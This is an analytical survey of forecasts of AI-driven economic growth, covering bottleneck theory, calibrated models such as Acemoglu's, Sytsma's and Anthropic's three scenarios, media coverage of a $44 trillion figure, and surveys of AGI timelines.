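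David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a similar curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, but allowed for random shocks. The central projection in his 2020 paper reaches infinity in 2047. He treated this more as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable than as a prediction. Growth in recent decades had also been slower than his curve implied, as one would expect if the population feedback had stopped working.

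In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson modeled the same history of world output as three periods, each with its own steady growth rate.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies about 140 times as fast as farming ones. Another jump of either size would make the economy double every 9 to 16 days. That calculation assumes an industrial doubling time of about six years, which the fitted curve approaches gradually, but the world economy has never doubled nearly that fast. Two past jumps are also very little evidence about the size of a third, and the pattern is no evidence that AI would cause it.

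All these fits depend on estimates of ancient population and output that are partly guesswork, but they do show that 2% growth is recent and not a law of nature. Tamay Besiroglu made this point in the Asterisk debate, where he called acceleration on the scale under discussion "something of a historical norm". He also noted that countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones, though the leading economies have nobody to copy. Matt Clancy replied to such arguments that people should trust a model's simplifications less the further they take it from what it was built to explain.

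### Bottlenecks

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians, and as much of their time, as when it was written. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise take jobs in industries where productivity has grown. The result, known as Baumol's cost disease, is that fast-improving industries become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, while slow-improving ones become expensive and grow. In US farming, for example, productivity has grown by 3.3% a year since 1950, far faster than in private business as a whole, and farming now makes up only about 1% of the economy.

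Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but the automated tasks become so cheap that people spend less on them. The two effects can cancel out, so growth stays steady even as automation approaches 100%. Growth can still explode if AI automates all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas.

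How tightly a slow task limits the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another in production. Suppose an economy has two equal groups of tasks, office work and physical work, with an elasticity of 0.5. If X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each, output is

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂).

Both amounts start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI makes office work ten times as plentiful, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or 1.82. If office work becomes unlimited, 1/X₁ falls to zero and output rises to 2, so more office work alone can never do more than double output. If the change took ten years, it would add about 7% a year to output for that decade and nothing afterwards.

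Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

This assumes that the people and machines that did those tasks don't move to others. If all the office workers in the example switched to physical work and were equally good at it, X₂ would double and output would be four times its original level. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the gain this way. The table shows how large the economy in the two-group example becomes at different elasticities, given a starting size of 1.

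| Elasticity | Office work 100 times as plentiful | Office work free | Free, and office workers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of X₁ × X₂. If office work grows by 20% a year and physical work doesn't grow, output grows by about 10% a year for as long as this continues. At an elasticity above 1, people can do without physical work, so the economy eventually grows almost as fast as office work. Automating some of the tasks can therefore produce a lasting increase in growth if the elasticity is 1 or more, but below 1 it raises only the level of output.

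Whether workers move to other tasks matters more as automation spreads. With an elasticity of 0.3, making 95% of tasks free multiplies output by 3.6 if nobody moves and by 72 if everyone moves to the remaining 5%. Spread over 30 years, those gains add about 4% and 15% a year, respectively. Full movement is unrealistic over a few years, because a displaced programmer can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician. It is more plausible over 30 years. Jones and Tonetti allow for it in their full model, but not in this calculation.

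### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Studies have mostly measured substitution between capital and labour, and those they cite give estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that these figures are upper limits for substitution between tasks, because the figures also include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a higher range, from 0.45 to 0.87. If a change frees half of all tasks, the gain is about a third with an elasticity of 0.3 and about a hundredfold with 0.87, even if no workers change tasks.

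If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen as it became cheaper. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is strong evidence about the computers of the past 25 years but weaker evidence about AI that can take over whole jobs, because most earlier software still needed a person to use it.

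William Nordhaus had already proposed similar tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). For example, if information technology were about to cause explosive growth, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising. Most of the tests were negative, and the trends that did point towards explosive growth were so slow that it would have been many decades away. His data predate generative AI, but economists can repeat the tests, and a sustained rise in computing's share of income would be one of the earliest signs that the old pattern had changed.

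In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. AI that did all of it for free would raise output by only 18% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.3, and by 50% if it were 0.5. If only software became free, output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, because software is about 2% of the economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses Jones's version of this argument to conclude that AI can keep improving very rapidly without adding much to growth in the medium term.

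### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, but that set has kept growing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth that followed, even with much better machines for the tasks already automated. Growth has therefore come largely from removing one bottleneck after another.

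Jones and Tonetti's estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when, and they describe their paper as preliminary. In their main estimate for private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms automated tasks at only half the rate in ChatGPT's answers, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Their model of the future has a threshold for explosive growth, like the one for research. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, Φ is 0.95, slightly too low for an explosion. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06, which is high enough. Explosive growth is therefore possible even with an elasticity well below 1, but it is delayed until machines do nearly all tasks. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate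 at which people get better at them.

In some models, bottlenecks disappear faster. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using machines produces data that helps automate more tasks, and automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect on capital's share of income. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated. Economists who agree that bottlenecks exist can therefore still disagree about growth by a factor of ten.

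### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine reasons why AI might not raise world growth to the explosive rate of 30% a year. For each, they estimated how likely it is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do nearly all work.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains are too large for worldwide restrictions to last |
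| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Output could grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation spreads slowly | 10–33% | The last tasks to go bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Official estimates have rarely been biased in one direction |
| New ideas are too hard to find | 1–10% | More AI workers could be enough |
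| People prefer human services | 1–10% | These are probably only 5–10% of tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits output | 1–10% | The limits are very far away |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu reply with an example from the Industrial Revolution, when Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery. People smuggled out both from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a government can find a large data centre more easily than a smuggled blueprint. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this, but they expect training to need less hardware over time.

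On land and energy, they point out that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that far more sunlight reaches Earth than people use as energy. At 30% a year, output would grow a hundredfold in about 17 and a half years, so even a hard limit at that level would leave room for a period of explosive growth. But the speed at which people can build power stations, mines and factories could limit growth much sooner than the supply of land and energy. Their best precedent for rapid building is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%.

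A more serious objection is that automation could be slow. If output increased 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12% a year, well short of explosive growth of 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at most, and that growth would be fastest towards the end because removing the last bottlenecks has the largest effect. Even in the 80-year case, though, the economy would double every six years, and growth would be far above anything rich countries have experienced.

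If AI is unreliable, people may have to supervise it, which would limit growth. Suppose people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were a third. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output would then rise only eightfold, even if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If none of them moved, output would only double. Erdil and Besiroglu consider both the quarter and the third pessimistic.

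They conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33% to 66%. If the nine objections were independent, their estimates for each one would imply a lower chance that none of them prevented explosive growth, between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the middle of each range. They argue that the objections are correlated, because very capable AI would help to overcome several of them at once. That seems right, but much of their optimism depends on the strength of the correlation, which they don't estimate.

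### Moll and Imas's case for 4% to 5%

Moll and Imas dispute near-term forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's. They argue against double-digit growth only for the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so Erdil and Besiroglu could be right as well.

They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

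- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to messy jobs, personal services and scarce physical goods.
- Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The first assumption matters because a few slow industries can postpone most of the gains. Baumol's cost disease directly threatens the second. When the elasticity is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes cheap, so rapid progress in an automated industry counts for less and less in GDP. The third assumption faces a more ordinary economic problem. A company that expects weak demand won't build new factories, even if AI could run them cheaply.

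The fifth assumption, explosive progress in research, may not be necessary. It would make double-digit growth much easier to reach, but in the economy of machine workers, growth can pass 10% with fixed technology if the hardware is cheap and lasts long enough. The other four assumptions seem close to necessary, though cyberattacks would have to do enormous and repeated damage to keep growth below 10% for a decade. The assumptions are also correlated, for the same reason as the nine objections, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance of double-digit growth.

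Moll and Imas call the uncertainty enormous and don't present their baseline of 4% to 5% growth as a forecast. In the bottleneck calculations, output would rise by 50% if AI did all cognitive work for free, the elasticity were 0.5 and nobody changed jobs. Spread over 15 years on top of 2% ordinary growth, that comes to 4.8% a year, which is within the baseline range. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth would be 3.1% a year. Even their baseline therefore allows for very large changes in office work. Double-digit growth would probably require machines to take over much of the physical work as well, or many displaced workers to move into it quickly.

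They also suggest why AI insiders expect more growth. People who see AI transform their own work may assume that the rest of the economy will change as fast. Others may reason from self-interest or be drawn to the mathematics of growth theory. The first explanation is plausible because much of the early progress has been in software. But economists could make a similar mistake by relying on evidence from decades when machines always needed people.

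Two replies to Jones and Tonetti also apply to Moll and Imas, who wrote later. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups largely to economists' view that weak links are a serious constraint. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. That forecast falls within Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years, so it conflicts with theirs. The two sides disagree more about how soon machines can do the work that still requires people than about the theory, which they largely share.

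## What calibrated models predict for AI and growth

Economists calibrate a growth model by choosing figures for what AI can do, how soon people will use it and how easily one input can replace another. They then calculate the growth that follows. Their results range from barely above the usual 2% a year to 30% or more. The models share much of their economics, so most of the gap comes from different assumptions about AI.

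### Estimates that count tasks

Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) takes one line of arithmetic. By a theorem of the economist Charles Hulten, a cost saving on one task raises total factor productivity (TFP) by roughly the saving times the task's share of the economy. Acemoglu starts with about 20% of US tasks that AI could affect, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. This gives the 4.6% of tasks for which his estimate is known. In early experiments AI cut labour costs by about 27%, and labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Over ten years, TFP therefore rises by

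0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

Firms would also invest more, which makes the effect on GDP somewhat larger. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) puts Acemoglu's estimate at 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of growth a year.

The 23% is probably the weakest of the three inputs. Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay to adapt a system to each task. A language model can do many kinds of office work without that expense. Even if firms automated every exposed task, though, the gain would be only 2.9% over the decade. A much higher estimate also requires AI that can do more kinds of work or save more on each one.

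Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs assumed in 2023 that AI could automate about a quarter of US work, more than five times Acemoglu's share. They also assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs and add to output in those jobs. They estimated that AI would add roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for ten years after adoption becomes widespread.

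Official and academic forecasters have mostly been closer to Acemoglu. The OECD study, which estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker, is in between. In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind Anthropic's scenarios, lists both the Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs forecasts as comparable to a gain of 8.3% by 2030. That seems to be a mistake, since Penn Wharton's gain is less than a fifth as large and arrives five years later.

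### Tools and agents

Sytsma models two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people in their work, so the size of the human population limits production and research. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and investors can add more of them by buying computing power. Because nobody knows the right parameter values, he runs the model many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

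The economy in Tool World grows only about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy without AI. The economy in Agent World grows by an average of 4% to 6% a year. The mean gap between the two worlds is 3.8 points, and the median is 2.6.

Sytsma also reports that Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, on average. That average overstates the typical result because in a few runs Agent World becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median gap would make it about 1.7 times as large.

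Most of the variation comes from how many AI agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much of its output the economy invests in computing. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. At the other extreme, economies where AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce grow at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. In this model, double-digit growth therefore requires human-level AI that is also cheap enough to run in enormous numbers.

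Sytsma assumes that developers make the agents safe and that the transition costs nothing, so he presents Agent World as an upper bound on the benefits. He doesn't offer either world as a prediction.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and his co-authors extend Acemoglu's method to larger changes. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. AI directly affects only the cognitive group, which employs 62% of US workers. The model has no advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at the start of 2030.

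| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which people use it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's tasks done without a worker | Varies by scenario | 50% | 75% | 90% |
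| New human tasks per 100 automated | Varies by scenario | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The figures for 2026 come partly from data. The 14% measures how people use Anthropic's model, Claude, at work. The 10% is a judgement based on 18% of US firms using AI in late 2025, most of them for only a few tasks. The figures for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

The gain in TFP is approximately labour's share of income, 0.6, times the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share on which people use it, and the productivity gain in logarithms. For the substantial scenario, this gives

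0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

The same multiplication gives 0.7% for the modest scenario and 14.4% for the extreme one, where the exact solution is 13.4%. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, except that AI does 4% of tasks by 2030 instead of 4.6% in the mid-2030s.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
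| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP at 2025 prices | $33.5 trillion | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital above the path without AI | 0 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
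| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because the machines that take over tasks are capital, and firms build many of them. The result therefore depends on how readily investors supply the money. In the extreme scenario, capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price firms pay to use it. If it grew by only 1%, GDP would be 21.3% above the path without AI instead of 32.4%, and average wages would be 9.2% below that path. If investors supplied any amount at the old price, GDP would be 43.3% higher and wages 30.1% higher. Korinek and his co-authors chose the fairly high figure of 3% because companies can raise money for data centres worldwide and build them in a year or two.

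The 15% growth rate applies only to the last year of the extreme scenario. GDP rises by about 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10% a year.

Anthropic's public explorer for the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists growth of 15% a year with a doubling time of 4.5 years, but doubling at that rate would take 5.0 years. This small error comes from rounding a logarithmic growth rate and presenting it as an ordinary one. The technical report gives growth of 15.4% as a change in logarithms, so the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.154, or 4.5 years. In ordinary percentages, that growth rate is 16.6%.

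Faster research contributes little to growth in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Research spending rises with GDP, but a 1% increase in research eventually adds only about 0.35% to the stock of ideas, and the gain takes decades to build up. New ideas don't automate further tasks in the model, so research cannot set off the self-reinforcing growth that some theories allow. The model captures any benefit from self-improving AI only through its assumptions about AI's abilities and productivity. Korinek and his co-authors call their research effect "likely a lower bound", and in a 2026 paper that Korinek co-wrote with Tom Davidson, automated research does produce explosive growth.

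In the extreme scenario, the country becomes far richer, but the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output, and total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Wages are 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and 33.6% higher in other jobs, where workers have become relatively scarce. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

Outside economists who commented on a draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. According to Anthropic, some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

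### How the $44 trillion scenario became a forecast

When Anthropic published the model in September, coverage mostly presented the three scenarios together. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) described them as "radically different paths" and said the most extreme had no historical precedent.

On 17 October, Jack Clark presented the extreme figure in the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. He said "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable, and gave policymakers "a small number of years" to act. His condition for the $44 trillion, as Financial Express quotes him, was that AI models "diffuse into the economy in the coming year".

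Clark's condition is much looser than the scenario's, which requires AI to do 30% of all work tasks by 2030, 90% of them without a worker. AI could spread a great deal in a year and still fall far short of that. To reach 30% from 1.4% in mid-2026, the share would have to double about every nine and a half months.

The month before, he had told NPR that AI would get "really, really good" but would "make its way into the economy more slowly", according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). In March 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), he had expected growth of 3% to 5%, not 20% to 30%. Both statements fit the substantial scenario better than the extreme one. He may have changed his mind, since he told the Bangkok audience that convincing evidence of a singularity had appeared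 that year.

Clark's explanation of the figure doesn't match the model either. He said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions, and pointed to AI's effect on scientific discovery. In the model, almost all of the growth comes from automating existing office work and building the machines to do it. The $44 trillion figure therefore isn't evidence that new inventions are coming, though such growth may well require them in reality.

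News reports then dropped more of the context. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, relaying Reuters in *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), wrote that one of Anthropic's models was "forecasting that under certain conditions" AI could raise US output by almost 50%. This wording keeps the condition but overstates AI's effect. GDP would reach $33.5 trillion without AI, and AI would add about $10.9 trillion to that, or 32.4%.

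BOL News left the condition out of its headline, "AI Fuels US Economic Boom to $44T by 2030", and repeated The News International's claim that output would nearly double. Financial Express, however, explicitly said that the figure was not a prediction.

### Models of full automation

Growth can go even higher in models where machines eventually do physical work too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity, and machines can do more complex tasks as computing power grows. Machines can do every task within 20 years in their main AGI scenario, and in five years in a more aggressive one. Growth reaches about 18% a year.

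The results of their model depend most on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. If it does, machines eventually reach it, and output can then grow as fast as people build machines. Wages collapse, because employers will pay a worker no more than they would pay for a machine that does the same job. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, people keep their jobs and wages can keep rising. Nobody can measure this limit directly, so the 18% is mainly an estimate of what full automation would do and is little help in predicting when it will happen.

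In Epoch AI's GATE model, the pace of automation depends on investment. Investors buy computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. The timing depends mainly on how much computing power it takes to automate all work. With some reasonable parameters, growth reaches 30% a year.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote GATE, are much more confident about explosive growth than about early AGI. When Patel interviewed them for *AGI is still 30 years away*, they put AGI in 2045 or later. They had by then left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work and would profit from the automation they expect. Besiroglu objected to the term "intelligence explosion", which he compared to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well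 as steam power. He expects rapid growth from AI to need a similar range of changes, which helps explain how he and Erdil can defend both a growth rate of 30% and an AGI date two decades away.

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson examined whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Using a range of growth models, he concluded that this was plausible if AI could replace people across most work, including research. The result depends largely on how completely AI can replace them and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. His deadline is about 70 years later than Anthropic's, so US growth of 2% a year until the 2080s would still be consistent with his conclusion.

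### Changing one assumption at a time

Small differences in each assumption multiply into very large differences in the result. The table starts from Anthropic's modest scenario, replaces its assumptions with those of the extreme scenario, and calculates TFP with the simple multiplication.

| Change to the modest scenario | Gain in TFP by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI can affect 50% of tasks instead of 20% | 1.8% |
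| People use AI on 60% of those tasks instead of 20% | 2.2% |
| AI raises productivity on each by 123% instead of 35% | 1.9% |
| All three | 14.4% |

Each change multiplies the gain by at most about three, but together they multiply it by 20. Two economists who disagree only moderately about each assumption could therefore publish forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. Adoption matters so much for the same reason. If AI had all the abilities of the extreme scenario but people used it on only 20% of the tasks it could affect, the gain in TFP would be 4.8%, a third of the full amount.

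The effect on annual growth also depends heavily on how long the gain takes. A 32.4% rise in GDP from AI would add about 2.8% a year if spread over ten years, but more than 8% a year if it happened in the three and a half years from mid-2026.

Models of full automation differ in kind from these because they remove a limit instead of changing a parameter. In Anthropic's model, AI can take over at most the cognitive tasks that make up 62% of work, and people still have to do the rest. If machines can do everything, growth need not fall back after those tasks are automated. Sytsma isolates this difference by comparing a world where AI can replace people with one where it can't. Allowing replacement raises average growth from about 2% to between 4% and 6%, and whether growth stays there or goes far higher depends on the cost of running each agent.

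### What the technologists' figures require

For US growth to reach 4% in 2027, as Elon Musk guesses, AI would have to spread faster than in the substantial scenario but much more slowly than in the extreme one. Solving the technical report's equations for that year, ignoring unemployment, gives growth of about 3.3% in the substantial scenario and 7% in the extreme one. Musk's estimate that AI will add 20% to 30% to output is close to the extreme scenario if he means by 2030, but compatible with much slower adoption if he means over ten years.

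Dario Amodei's growth figure of 10% to 15% nearly matches the extreme scenario's average and final-year growth. Growth that fast requires AI to do about half of today's cognitive work by 2030, hardly any new cognitive tasks to appear for people, and investors to supply over 50% more capital than they otherwise would. It doesn't require robots or a research breakthrough, at least for a few years. Amodei's forecasts for powerful AI address only the first of the three requirements, and only in part, because firms must also be willing to hand the work over to AI.

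Musk's tenfold increase in ten years, or 26% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% a year both exceed any growth rate in Anthropic's scenarios. Reaching either rate would require machines that can also do nearly all physical work, and factories that can build those machines fast enough. Growth of 100% a year exceeds even Sytsma's very high runs. If Agent World were a thousand times as large as Tool World by 2045, its size relative to Tool World would have grown by only about 41% a year.

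O'Neill and colleagues chart five very different AI futures by extending each study's average growth rate to 2050. This can mislead because it treats a temporary burst of growth as permanent, so the table below gives the period to which each rate applies. It uses ordinary annual growth rates and assumes that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. GATE's and Davidson's rates are for world output, so the 2% baseline doesn't apply to them.

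| Model | What AI does | How fast | What matters most | Annual growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks, 14% more cheaply | Over ten years | Share of tasks worth automating | 2.1% to 2.2% | 32 to 33 |
| Penn Wharton | Saves labour on exposed tasks | Peak year, 2032 | Pace of adoption | 2.2% | 32 |
| Sytsma, Tool World | Only helps people | Average, 2025 to 2045 | Human population | 2.2% | 32 |
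| Anthropic, modest | 4% of tasks | Year to January 2030 | Abilities, adoption and gain per task | 2.4% | 29 |
| OECD | Raises output per worker | Over ten years | Adoption and exposure | 2.4% to 2.9% | 24 to 29 |
| Goldman Sachs | About a quarter of work | Ten years after wide adoption | Share of work automated | 3.5% | 20 |
| Anthropic, substantial | 12% of tasks | Year to January 2030 | Abilities, adoption and gain per task | 5.5% | 13 |
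| Sytsma, Agent World | Any job | Average, 2025 to 2045 | Agents per unit of computing power | 4% to 6% | 12 to 18 |
| Anthropic, extreme | 30% of tasks | Year to January 2030 | Abilities, adoption and gain per task | 16.6% | 4.5 |
| Korinek and Suh | Eventually every task | Full automation within 20 years | Whether task complexity has a limit | 18% | 4.2 |
| GATE | Eventually every task | Depends on investment | Computing power needed for full automation | 30% | 2.6 |
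| Davidson | Most work, including research | Some time before 2100 | How fully AI replaces people | Above 30% | Under 2.6 |

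## Surveys, prediction platforms, bets and interest rates

Growth models show what follows from their assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are. Many people outside the AI companies have estimated the probability of AGI or rapid growth, and a few have bet money on the outcome. Survey respondents gain little from naming an early date, while bettors and bond investors lose money if they are wrong. Most of these people expect later AGI and much slower growth than the heads of AI companies do.

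### When researchers and forecasters expect AGI

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. AI Impacts published the latest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

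The main question is when there will be a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", which would beat human workers at every task, exists. The researchers' combined answer in the latest survey was 2042, compared with 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys, a slippage of −4.3 years per calendar year. Few executives have revised their dates that quickly, but the researchers started from much later ones.

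AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The answers also predate the progress of 2025 and 2026. A survey of the whole field today would therefore probably give an earlier date than 2042.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance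 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Someone who held all the median views would think AGI as likely as not by around 2057, rather than 2050. That person's overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80% × 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between its values for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%).

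Users of Metaculus, who compete for points and reputation, expect AGI much sooner. In late July 2026 the site's median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The weaker threshold requires passing a set of tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. The stronger one adds harder tests and a robot that can assemble a model car. In 2020 the median for the stronger question was roughly half a century away, and by the end of 2024 it was about 2031. Since then it has moved slightly later, by about as much time as has passed.

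The earliest dates come from a survey of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The survey defined AGI fairly loosely, as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. With so few respondents, the survey is only weak evidence that researchers now agree with the executives.

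| Forecasters | When asked | Threshold | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Non-physical professional work | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Non-physical professional work | 2047 if before 2100 |
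| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Set of tests, including a robot | October 2032 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Researchers, Cybernews | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks | 2028 to 2031 |

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, noted that nearly all of the institute's forecasts fell far short of what heads of AI companies were saying about superintelligence. The panel may well be too cautious, as earlier panels were about benchmarks. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge announced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, but the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize.

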